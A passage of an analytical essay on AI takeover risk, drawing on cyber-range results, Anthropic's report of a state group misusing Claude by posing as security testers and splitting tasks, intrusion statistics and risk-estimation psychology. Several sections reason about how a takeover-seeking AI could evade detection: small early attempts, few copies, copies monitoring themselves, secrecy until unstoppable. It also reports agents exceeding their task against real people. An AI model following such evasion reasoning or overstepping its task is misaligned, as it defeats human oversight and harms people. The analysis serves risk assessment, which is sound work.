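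By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed one test network in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had done so in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second network, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

These results show that an AI can now complete a chain of 32 steps. They provide little evidence about the intruder's dilemma, because The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tools and didn't penalize models for setting off alarms. Models failed by getting stuck rather than by being caught. The models also started with access to the network, so they didn't have to get past the early stages of the kill chain.

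Even a small chance of being noticed at each step would matter a lot over an attack this long. An intruder with a 2% chance of being noticed at each of the 32 steps would finish the attack unnoticed 52% of the time, and one with a 5% chance only 19% of the time. These figures assume that each step gives the defenders a separate chance to notice the intruder, but describing one action as two steps doesn't give them another chance.

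AISI has since built a better-protected network called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both of OpenAI's Astra models had beaten it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the newer Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and the older one in all 11 that it finished. The newer model typically took about 15 hours and cost $168. AISI also saw the models build and repair their own tools, so it is now hard to argue that attackers must reuse tools because new ones are expensive.

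Zero Energy had automatic protection software on its computers, and the models got past it. But it had no security team, and neither people nor an AI responded to the attack, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes. OpenAI's safeguards were off, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results are not evidence that a model "could evade a capable security operations team", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, so the lack of a security team may not make it much easier to attack than the average company.

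We still don't know whether a good security team would catch these models. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) found that AI agents carrying out simulated attacks left many of the traces that standard monitoring looks for. The study did not measure how often those traces would have raised a convincing alarm. The agents also had no particular reason to hide, so an AI trying to avoid detection might leave fewer traces.

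### A real campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its model Claude to break into other organizations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in.

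Claude's training should have led it to refuse. The group got around this by claiming to work for security companies testing their clients' defenses, and by splitting the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic says that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually led to its detection.

The campaign fits Bejtlich's argument fairly well. The group had many targets and used one AI service for all of them, so the company that ran the service could see the whole operation. But an AI that had copied itself onto computers its developer didn't control would have no such company watching it.

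Detection also came too late for some victims. Anthropic took ten days to work out how far the campaign had spread, closing accounts as it found them. It had evidence that the group had already passed its access to other teams. Closing the accounts stopped the group from using Claude through them, but it could not remove anyone from a network they had already entered.

The account is Anthropic's own, and the company could see only what people did with Claude. According to the account, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, which helped the defenders because the human operators had to check its results. Newer models may do this less, which would leave the operators less to do.

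Attacking many targets at once allows many attempts before anyone can respond. Even if the group had only a 10% chance of breaking into each of 30 independent targets, it would have had a 96% chance of getting into at least one. That would count as success for spies, who can profit from any of the 30.

### How long intruders stay hidden

Google's security company Mandiant investigates break-ins and measures dwell time, which is how long an intruder is in a network before the victim finds out. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who had got jobs as remote IT workers. Intruders who used a hidden program called BRICKSTORM stayed for an average of 393 days.

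These intruders had all completed several stages of the kill chain, and most then had days or months to carry out the rest. The newer Astra model needed about 15 hours to take over Zero Energy, well within the typical 14 days. The comparison is rough because the model didn't have to avoid detection, and a stealthy attack would probably take longer.

How much a short dwell time helps a defender depends on how long the intruder needs. If the chance of discovery were the same every day, defenders with a median dwell time of 14 days would find an intruder within a month 77% of the time, and defenders with a median of 122 days would do so only 16% of the time. An attack that takes a day could succeed against either defender, while an intruder who needs two years would probably be discovered even by the slower one.

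Real detection is less regular than that, and Mandiant's figures probably make defenders look better than they are. Mandiant can measure only the break-ins that someone discovered and asked it to investigate. The 14-day figure also includes cases where the attacker had already succeeded. Victims first learned about the break-in from the attackers in 14% of all investigations, and in 44% of those involving ransomware, where criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Another 34% of all victims first heard from an outsider, and only 52% found the first evidence on their own.

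Attackers are also cooperating more quickly. Some groups specialize in breaking in, then pass their access to others who do the damage. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time between break-in and handoff fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, mainly because the first group now sets everything up in advance for the second. A security team that treats the first alarm as minor could therefore face a much more dangerous group within seconds.

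### What would count as catching a takeover?

When a company finds an intruder, everyone agrees that the intruder should not be there, but people who noticed an AI behaving strangely would first have to decide what it was doing. An AI that copies files it was not supposed to touch could be trying to escape or doing an ordinary task badly. An AI could also hide its plan by dividing the work into harmless-looking pieces, as GTG-1002 did.

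Someone would then have to convince the people with the power to act, and they would have to shut down every copy, including any on computers they didn't know about. So detecting an attempt isn't enough to stop the AI. If noticing, understanding, persuading and shutting down each worked 80% of the time, a warning sign would lead to a complete shutdown only 41% of the time. By the formula above, an AI with a 21% chance of success on each attempt would then have a 39% chance of eventually succeeding.

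A case at AISI shows how people respond to milder incidents. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. It paused its riskiest tests, tightened the agents' internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October it had restarted most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

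That was a sensible response to an accident, and nothing suggests that the agents were trying to seize control. But detection led to better defenses and then to more runs, not to a permanent stop. If a real takeover attempt looked like an accident, people would probably respond the same way, and the AI's successors would get more attempts, though under closer observation. An obvious attempt would presumably get a much stronger response, so a cautious AI has a reason to keep its early attempts small.

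An AI also needs secrecy only until people can no longer stop it. Ransomware gangs announce themselves once they have locked the files, and an AI that controlled enough power plants or weapons could be just as open. If it had to stay hidden for only three of seven stages, and had an 80% chance of getting through each, its chance of getting through all three would be 51%. In Sotala's gradual scenario, it might have nothing to hide, because people would be handing over control on purpose.

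### Do many copies count as many attempts?

An AI can run as many copies of itself as it has computers for, so it may seem to have as many attempts as it likes. The answer depends on whether catching one copy exposes the others. Suppose ten copies each have a 21% chance of passing all seven stages unseen:

| How the copies are related | Chance that the plan works |
|---|---|
| They act independently, and any one that gets through is enough | 90% |
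| They act independently, but catching any one of them ends the plan | About 1 in 6 million |
| They all get through or all get caught | 21% |

Spies who break into separate companies are close to the case in the top row. A takeover could be much closer to the case in the middle row, because people who discovered one copy of the AI would look for the others, which would resemble it. An AI in that position should use as few copies as possible, since each additional copy gives people another chance to discover the plan, which is the problem Bejtlich described.

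But catching one copy helps only if people can shut down the others in time. Ten copies that all finish within an hour have effectively made ten attempts, even if somebody notices one of them after ten minutes. Defenders who need ten days, as Anthropic did to map the GTG-1002 campaign, could do little about a plan that takes one day. An AI that could carry out its whole plan quickly would benefit from acting through many copies at once, but one that needed a year to build factories would have to keep every copy hidden for that year.

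Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes. If ten copies try the same trick against the same defenses and one fails, the others probably will too, so they are closer to one attempt than ten. Copies can instead work on different parts of one attack. *Introducing SOLVE+*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, mentions a group of AI agents that recently kept up an intrusion for several days and got past several security boundaries. Working together like this makes a single attempt faster and more skilled.

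### Seven barriers or one?

The 21% figure assumes that each stage gives the defenders an independent chance to notice the intruder. If they monitor all seven with the same software, an intruder that the software can't detect will get past all seven stages. Each stage would still let 80% of intruders through, but they would be the same 80% every time, so the chance of passing all seven would be 80% instead of 21%.

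A partial overlap also weakens the defense a lot. Suppose that half of all intruders work where the defenders can't see them, and that the defenders catch the other half 40% of the time at each stage. Each stage still lets through 80% of intruders on average, but 51% now get through all seven.

Mandiant's investigations show that such blind spots are common. Security teams rely heavily on monitoring software that runs on ordinary computers but often can't run on the devices that connect a network to the internet or on the systems that host many virtual computers on one machine. Intruders who settle there can stay for more than a year. Many organizations also delete their activity logs after 90 days, so when they find an intruder after 393 days, they can't tell how the intruder got in. They may then leave that route open, which makes the next attempt easier.

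Defenders can reduce the overlap by watching in different ways. A bank can notice a strange payment, or an employee can wonder why a machine is running at night, even if security software didn't detect the break-in. A takeover that needed money, materials and people would leave traces in many such places, so seven separate barriers are more plausible for it than for a theft of data.

The overlap would grow if the same kind of AI did all the monitoring. Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyze the data from the GTG-1002 investigation. This made sense because people were directing the attack, and Claude had no plan of its own to hide. If an AI were the attacker and a copy of it read the logs, one monitoring failure could get the attacker past every stage the logs covered.

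## How often do attacks use routes the defenders had not listed?

The answer depends on how broadly the defenders describe a route. The last of the three e-mails that intruders sent to Lockheed Martin in 2009 exploited a zero-day flaw, so no defender could have listed it. But security teams already expected malicious attachments. The attack therefore counts as unlisted only if the list named particular flaws rather than kinds of attack.

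People who warn of unlisted routes to AI takeover may mean a new way to carry out a familiar plan, or a kind of attack that nobody has imagined. Security records contain many new ways to carry out familiar attacks and very few new kinds of attack.

### Attacks that broke an assumption

Security engineers rely on assumptions about what an attacker can see and do, and a few attacks became famous because they proved one of these assumptions false. In 1996, the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could work out a secret key by measuring how long a computer took to use it. Designers had assumed that an attacker would see only the messages, so their mathematics was correct but did not account for timing.

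In 2014, researchers described an effect now called Rowhammer, in which repeatedly reading one part of a memory chip can change data stored nearby. Programmers had assumed that a program could change only the memory it had permission to write to.

In 2018, researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown, which together affected most modern processors. A processor saves time by starting work that a program will probably need, and discards the results if the program doesn't need them. Chip designers had assumed nobody could learn anything from the discarded work, but it left traces that could reveal passwords and other secrets.

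Nearly everyone in the field shared these assumptions, so a company could have dealt with every attack on its list and still been exposed. This is good evidence that experts can all overlook the same thing. But the general idea behind Spectre and Meltdown was familiar. They read those traces by timing, which Kocher's paper had described 22 years earlier, and the new step was to apply it to discarded work. Researchers also published all three discoveries before any known attack had used them, which gave manufacturers a chance to respond.

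### Counting zero-days

Zero-days are a much more common kind of surprise. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's latest annual review, counted 90 that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. It defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers used before a fix was publicly available, so the makers may already have known about some of these flaws.

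The 90 include only the cases that somebody detected and disclosed, and the total also depends on who is counting. Charrier and colleagues count between 60 and 100 for every year since 2021, but The Record's *More than 40% of zero-days in 2022 were variants of previous vulnerabilities* gives an earlier Google count of 41 for 2022.

All 90 flaws were surprises, but almost all seem to have been of familiar kinds. About 35% were errors in how a program handles memory. Others came from failing to check what users had entered or were allowed to do. Charrier and colleagues said the flaws showed the "omnipresence of known, yet prolific, problems". They thought one attack on Android phones might be of a kind not publicly known before, though they had already seen attackers get in the same way.

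Better defenses seem to have changed where unforeseen attacks occur more than how many there are. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the 2025 total, a historical low, while flaws in operating systems rose from 31 to 39. Browsers run web pages inside a sandbox, a sealed-off area meant to keep a malicious page away from the rest of the computer. All the sandbox escapes that Google analyzed in 2025 went through the operating system or hardware underneath, rather than through a flaw in the sandbox itself. Attackers appear to have switched to other routes, although Charrier and colleagues suspect that they have also become better at hiding their browser attacks.

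A higher count of zero-days doesn't always mean more attacks. Several attacks on phones needed three or more flaws in a row, so making phones harder to break into can raise the count without adding victims.

Attackers can also use stolen information to find new routes of attack. One espionage campaign targeted technology companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code. Google's researchers think this could help the spies find flaws in those companies' products that the companies have missed.

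### Old flaws in well-checked software

A list of known flaws can remain incomplete for decades even when many experts are checking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., April 2026) describes how Anthropic used the model to search widely used software. The model found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which nearly every major service that handles video relies on. Testers routinely feed FFmpeg millions of random files to see what makes it crash, but they had missed this flaw.

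The researchers gave the model a program's code and a short request to find a security flaw, and they told each copy to focus on a different file so that the copies wouldn't all report the same thing. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

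These examples show that even careful inspection can miss a route, but they don't show that the model can invent new kinds of attack. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because software can confirm them automatically. The FFmpeg flaw was also not very dangerous, and they thought it would be hard to exploit.

Outsiders could check very little of this at the time. Software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, so Anthropic withheld the details of the rest. It published digital fingerprints of some of the withheld findings so that people can later confirm it had them. Contractors working for Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

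Some critics think Anthropic exaggerated how exceptional its model was. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* points to another old flaw credited to Mythos Preview. The security company AISLE tested eight freely downloadable models on this flaw, and all of them detected it, including one costing 11 cents per million tokens. A flaw is easier to recognize when its location is known, so these models might not have found it by themselves. If they could have, Mythos Preview is less exceptional, but defenders have more to worry about because many more people could find such flaws.

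Anthropic initially gave only roughly 50 organizations, including Microsoft and Apple, access to Mythos so that defenders would have a head start, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, after a difficult transition. Each old flaw a software maker fixes leaves attackers with one fewer surprise to use, but only once people install the fix.

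### Repairs that left a way back in

Many zero-days are variants of flaws that were already known. Stone (2022), of Google's Project Zero, examined the 18 zero-days known to have been in use by mid-June 2022. At least nine were variants of flaws that makers had already patched, and four of those nine were variants of zero-days from 2021. For the whole of 2022, the figure was 17 of 41, according to Security Affairs' *In 2022, more than 40% of zero-day exploits used in the wild*. For 2020, Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, found that 25% were closely related to earlier flaws.

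Some makers had blocked only the path that a demonstration attack took, and attackers reached the same fault by another path. One fix ruled out numbers that were too large but not ones that were too small. In another case, a maker fixed a flaw in 2013 and accidentally undid the fix in 2016, and attackers were using the flaw in 2022.

Stone wants makers to find the underlying cause of each flaw and search for similar flaws, so that attackers have to start from scratch. This is like closing a node in an attack tree instead of one of the branches beneath it. Some programming languages are designed to go further and remove whole classes of flaw.

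A rebuttal of a takeover scenario can fail in the same way as a narrow patch, because a small change to the scenario may avoid the fault the rebuttal relies on. Yudkowsky made such a change when he switched from "diamondoid" to "covalently bonded" bacteria. But attackers who return with a variant prove that it works by breaking in, while someone who amends a scenario has only made it harder to refute and still has to show that the new version would work.

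The variants also suggest that attackers' inventiveness has limits. Stone thought that more thorough patching and testing could have prevented at least half of the zero-days in early 2022. If so, defenders already had the information they needed to prevent them. But 24 of the year's 41 zero-days were not variants of earlier flaws, so better patching would still have left many surprises.

Even a good patch closes a route only on devices that have received it. Beer (2022), also of Project Zero, warned that flaws a supplier had already fixed remained open on Android phones from Google, Samsung and others because the fixes had not yet reached them. Attackers could still have used these routes, although they were listed and fixes existed.

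Research on image classifiers, programs that label pictures, offers an older example of defenses that worked only against attacks the defenders had listed. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture with changes too small for a person to notice. The usual method calculates which small change would mislead the classifier most. In 2018, Anish Athalye and colleagues showed that many published defenses blocked this calculation without making the classifier harder to fool. Most of these defenses failed once the researchers estimated the most misleading change in a different way.

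Designers of later defenses knew about this problem and tried to test their own work with attacks adapted to it. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke a set of these defenses, which shows that people are bad at finding the weaknesses in something they have just built. We can't infer from this what share of all defenses would have failed, because the team chose the set to teach other researchers how to test a defense.

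The researchers could examine each classifier in detail and try again as often as they liked, which an AI attempting a takeover might not be able to do.

### How most break-ins start

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) is strong evidence that attackers seldom need a new idea. It covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. Most of those with a known starting point began in one of a few familiar ways:

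| How the intruder first got in | Previous report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited a software flaw | 20% | 31% |
| Phishing (a deceptive message) | 16% | 16% |
| Used stolen or otherwise compromised login details | 22% | 13% |
| Pretexting (a live conversation built on a false story) | Not listed | 6% |

The share for login details fell partly because of the new category, since some of the breaches now counted under pretexting also involved stolen passwords. Without that change, the share would have been 16%. Intruders also use login details after they get in, and including those cases, login details played a part in 39% of breaches. The wider category of human involvement, which includes honest mistakes as well as deception, reached 62%. These figures overlap, so they can't be added together.

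The 31% for software flaws includes zero-days, but most of the flaws under attack are ones that defenders know about. The US government's cybersecurity agency keeps a public list of flaws that attackers have used. In February 2026 the list had 1,526 entries, and 991 of them had some activity in the past year. Those 991 are about eleven times the number of zero-days Google counted for 2025, although the two counts used different methods. Attackers were using nearly half of the 991 almost every day, and 80% of that half dated from before 2024.

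Defenders often leave these flaws open. Organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in their systems, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to do so had risen from 32 days to 43. Verizon attributes this mainly to volume, since the median organization had 16 such flaws to fix in 2025, up from 11 the year before. A listed route can therefore remain open, so showing that experts already know about a takeover route does not show that anyone has blocked it.

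By early 2026, attackers who used AI still mostly sought help with known techniques. Verizon examined 793 people or groups that Anthropic had acted against for misusing its models between March 2025 and February 2026. The median one had sought help with about 15 different techniques. Verizon compared these with a public catalog of hacking techniques kept by the nonprofit MITRE, and found that 55 known malicious programs already used the typical technique. Less than 2.5% of the cases involved a technique used by one known program or none.

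That comparison couldn't have detected a completely new technique, because the researchers sorted everything into techniques already in the catalog. It also covers only the people Anthropic caught. Verizon's breach data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out. The Verizon team warned that its assessment of AI might be out of date by the time anyone read it.

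Attackers may also have used familiar methods because the targets were easy. Phyllis Lee of the nonprofit Center for Internet Security told Help Net Security that attackers prioritize "the most reliable paths to compromise". A criminal who can get in with a stolen password has no reason to spend months looking for a new kind of attack. Google's researchers found that attackers had developed new methods where the familiar paths are harder, as on phones. So Verizon's figures are good evidence of what attackers do when old methods work, but weaker evidence of what a determined attacker could do if those methods stopped working.

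### Do new kinds of attack cause mass harm?

Timing attacks, Rowhammer, Spectre and Meltdown are much better known for what they revealed than for any damage. None of them is among the leading ways attackers break in, according to Verizon, and no publicly known disaster has depended on one. They are hard to use, and attackers have had easier options. Ransomware, which featured in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's latest report, usually doesn't need such sophisticated techniques.

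Mass harm more often comes from attacks that have been public for years. In 1996, the same year as Kocher's paper, the hacker magazine Phrack published an article on exploiting a common memory error. Thirty years later, 89% of the organizations in Verizon's data on unpatched flaws had to fix memory-error flaws that attackers were known to have exploited. By then, attackers didn't need to be inventive, because they had many tools and examples to copy.

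Defenders may have less time to respond than they used to. Google's researchers report that Chinese espionage groups seem to be sharing new attack tools more quickly, and that the time between a flaw's announcement and its widespread exploitation is shrinking. AI could shorten it further. Anthropic's older model Opus 4.6 turned a set of Firefox flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Mozilla had already fixed these flaws, but such attacks still work on anyone who hasn't updated the browser.

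An unlisted flaw of a familiar kind can also do a lot of damage immediately if many organizations use the same product. In 2025, extortionists used a familiar kind of attack on Oracle's business software, exploiting at least one zero-day starting weeks before a fix was available, and then e-mailed threats to executives at numerous organizations. Nearly half of the breaches in Verizon's report involved an outside supplier, up from 30% the year before, so the number of organizations that a single unlisted flaw could affect is probably growing.

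Skeptics can therefore take less reassurance from the history of new attack classes. That history suggests that a completely new kind of attack is unlikely to cause a disaster on its first use, but an AI takeover plan wouldn't need one if it could combine several unknown flaws of known kinds.

### What the records leave out

A list of famous cases makes attacks by unlisted routes look more common and more successful than they are, because people rarely record the ones that fail. When an original attack fails, there is usually no victim, investigation or article. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing made an attack on Hugging Face that their testers had not planned for, and this got far more attention than an uneventful test could have.

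Breach records can miss attacks, including unfamiliar ones. An appendix to Verizon's report, by the risk expert Tony Martin-Vegue, explains that an attack gets into the data only if it succeeds, somebody notices it, and the details reach one of the report's contributors. Verizon also requires each incident to fit at least one known category of action, so it would leave out a case in which an intruder did something so unfamiliar that investigators couldn't say what had happened. Google's count of zero-days has a similar gap, because an attacker with a very good zero-day tries to keep it hidden.

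An invented example shows how much these filters matter. Suppose that in one year attackers make 1,000 attempts by listed routes, of which 5% succeed, and 50 attempts by unlisted routes, of which 40% succeed because nobody is ready for them. Defenders discover 80% of the successful attacks by listed routes but only 30% of those by unlisted routes. Journalists write about every discovered attack by an unlisted route but only a tenth of the discovered attacks by listed routes.

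| What is counted | Listed routes | Unlisted routes | Share that were unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 50 | 4.8% |
| Successful attacks | 50 | 20 | 28.6% |
| Successes that somebody discovers | 40 | 6 | 13.0% |
| Attacks in the news | 4 | 6 | 60.0% |

The four estimates of how often attackers use unlisted routes range from about one in twenty to more than half. A skeptic who relies on breach reports would say 13%, and a proponent who relies on famous cases would say 60%, though neither has miscounted.

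The discovered cases also don't show how likely an unlisted attempt is to succeed. The last three rows of the table would be the same if attackers had made 2,000 unlisted attempts and only 1% had succeeded, but an attacker with a new idea would then almost always fail, instead of having a good chance of success as in the original example. This difference matters a great deal for judging whether an AI would find an unlisted route, and measuring it requires counting failed attempts, which hardly anyone records. Estimating how many successes remain undiscovered is a separate problem with its own methods.

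The records also omit routes that were open but never used. Attackers could have used the flaw in OpenBSD at any time for 27 years, but as far as anyone knows, none did, so it would not have appeared in Google's count or Verizon's.

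## Can the risk from unlisted routes be estimated?

Anyone who estimates the risk of AI takeover by adding up named routes also has to estimate the risk from unnamed ones, because leaving them out treats their risk as zero. The obvious method is to ask knowledgeable people to guess. Psychologists have tested how people make this kind of guess, using the example of a car that won't start.

### All other problems

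Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people all or part of a fault tree of the reasons a car might fail to start. According to *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), college students imagined 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because the engine wouldn't start, and estimated how many of those delays each branch caused. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh called "all other problems". Some students saw a tree with three of the six named branches missing. The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

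Removing a branch from the page doesn't make cars more reliable, so its share should have moved to "all other problems". Most of it went to the branches that were still visible:

| Share of delays blamed on | Full tree (93 students) | Starter, ignition and mischief removed (29) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
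| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| All other problems, if the missing shares had moved there | – | 46.8% | 61.1% |

When the branches for starter, ignition and mischief were left out of the tree, people moved only about a sixth of those branches' combined share to "all other problems". When the battery, fuel and engine branches were left out, they moved just over a quarter. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought that starting failures of any kind were less likely.

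The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. The mechanics put 6.0% under "all other problems" on the full tree and 21.5% when the starter, ignition and mischief branches were missing. The second figure should have been 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share to "all other problems" and the students moved only 16%. But the two groups had only 13 and 16 mechanics, so the difference may not mean much. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who know more about a subject do better at this task but still don't fully correct for what is missing.

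The figures for what people should have answered come from students and mechanics who saw the full tree, not from repair records, so the experiment shows that people's estimates are inconsistent, not how often cars fail for unusual reasons. It does suggest that someone who has just read about hacking, bioweapons, persuasion and nanotechnology will assign too little probability to other routes. The shortfall could be larger for takeover, because the students already knew about batteries and ignition systems and only had to remember them, while nobody can remember a route that no one has thought of. It could also be smaller, if the routes that come to mind first matter most.

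### Longer lists and higher totals

Making the list longer should help, but it can cause the opposite mistake. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves, and that a more detailed description usually gets a higher probability. In their model, the judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is:

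P(H, A) = s(H) ÷ (s(H) + s(A))

Here s is support, meaning how strong the evidence for a description seems to the person judging it. Suppose a reader gives "AI takes over somehow" a support of 1 and "it doesn't" a support of 9, for an estimate of 10%. Without any new evidence, a proponent can name four routes with a support of 0.5 each, which raises the support for takeover to 2 and the estimate to 18%. A skeptic can then return the estimate to 10%, also without new evidence, by describing enough ways of catching the AI to double the support for the other side.

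Doctors do something similar. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues asked 59 hospital doctors about a woman with abdominal pain. Half estimated the chances of two diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50%. The other half saw the same list with three more diagnoses, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%. Gastroenteritis was on both lists, but doctors with the short list gave it 31% and those with the longer list gave it 16%.

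In that case the longer list may have improved the doctors' judgment by reminding them of illnesses they had overlooked. That explanation is less plausible for another of the experiments, in which four groups of specialists considered the same heart attack patient. Each group estimated the chance of a different outcome: dying in the hospital, dying within a year of leaving it, living between one and ten years, or living more than ten years. One of these had to happen, so the four averages should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 164%, and each was higher than the rate in the medical literature. Asking specialists about an outcome seems to have made them judge it more likely.

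These effects can change what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient with a fever and headache to 148 medical students. When the description mentioned sinusitis as one possible cause, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan. When it also mentioned several more serious illnesses, 32% did. *Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003) found that experienced auditors judged a hypothesis about a client more than twice as likely when it was split into four.

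More detail doesn't always raise the estimate, though. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, asked students questions such as how likely it was that a girl who loves her stuffed animals hates some kinds of pet. The average answer across all questions was 56.2 out of 100. Naming a typical example, such as tarantulas, made almost no difference, but naming an untypical one, such as horses, lowered the average to 44.6, although "horses or some other types of pets" covers the same possibilities. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found the same pattern. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found in six studies that extra detail often makes an event seem less likely, especially when people already had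 the details in mind, because a complicated description is harder to take in.

A proponent could therefore lower a listener's estimate of the total by illustrating "some route would work" with nanobots, or raise it by listing five familiar kinds of attack. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend describing all the possibilities in similar detail. For takeover, that would mean describing the ways an attempt could fail as fully as the ways it could succeed. This should make an estimate depend less on who wrote the lists, but it still doesn't show how much probability to leave for routes missing from both.

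### What nuclear regulators do about gaps

Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem for half a century. The US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the chance of a reactor core melting. It combined fault trees with event trees, which start from a fault and follow what happens as each safety system works or fails. According to *Can We Trust PSA?*, the nuclear industry now relies on this method almost exclusively. The method can assign a probability only to accidents that someone has included in the trees.

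In 1978 the Lewis Committee reviewed the study and praised its advances, but wrote that "we are certain that the error bands are understated." It could not say by how much. It blamed too little data, poor statistics and inconsistent handling of uncertainty. Slovic and colleagues add that the study set its ranges by a method known to make people overconfident. When people give a range they think has a 98% chance of containing the right answer, the answer falls outside it 20 to 50% of the time.

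Wider ranges would not have solved the problem of missing accidents, because an analyst can give a suitably wide range for every branch of a tree and still have left a branch out. The Lewis Committee accepted that nobody could make such a study complete in a strictly mathematical sense, so the most anyone could hope to show was that the omissions were small.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania happened the following year. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought the system had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Slovic and colleagues attribute the operators' mistakes to poor training and a badly designed control room. Risk analysts were familiar with both leaks and human error, but the way they combined was a surprise. The analysts had mostly considered things that operators might fail to do, and had paid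 much less attention to operators who misunderstood the plant and turned down a safety system that was working.

The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan was a different kind of failure. A tsunami flooded the plant's emergency power equipment, and three reactor cores melted. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of about that height was possible, but had not built defenses against it. Adding more hazards to the list would not have helped, because TEPCO already knew about this one.

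Completeness uncertainty is doubt about a risk estimate because the analysis may have left something out. The NRC separates the omissions that analysts know about from those they don't. If a study leaves out earthquakes, for example, analysts can estimate the most that earthquakes could add to the risk, or avoid using the study for decisions where earthquakes would matter. For unknown omissions, the NRC requires several layers of protection and generous safety margins instead of an estimate, and it won't let a plant remove a safeguard merely because the calculated risk is low.

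After Fukushima, the NRC also ordered American plants to be able to keep their reactors cool if they lost all normal and backup power, and most bought portable pumps and generators to do so. This equipment helps whatever the cause of the power loss, including causes no one has listed.

People assessing the risk of AI takeover lack the long record of minor faults that nuclear regulators have. If pumps fail more often than a nuclear study predicted, its estimate of the risk of a meltdown is probably wrong too. AI companies have begun to report incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, but nobody has a model of takeover precise enough to predict how many such incidents to expect.

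### Counting the kinds seen once

If there is a record of past events, it is sometimes possible to estimate how much is missing from it. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good worked out how while breaking codes in the Second World War, and Good published the method in 1953. The chance that the next observation will be of a kind never seen before is approximately:

number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of observations

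Suppose investigators record how intruders got in during 100 break-ins. They find 55 deceptive messages, 27 stolen passwords, 14 unpatched flaws and four other methods that each appear once. The estimated chance that the next break-in uses a new method is 4 ÷ 100, or 4%.

This works because a case picked at random from the 100 has a 4% chance of being one of the four whose method appears in none of the other 99. The share of cases whose method appears only once therefore shows how often the most recent case would have used a method not seen before.

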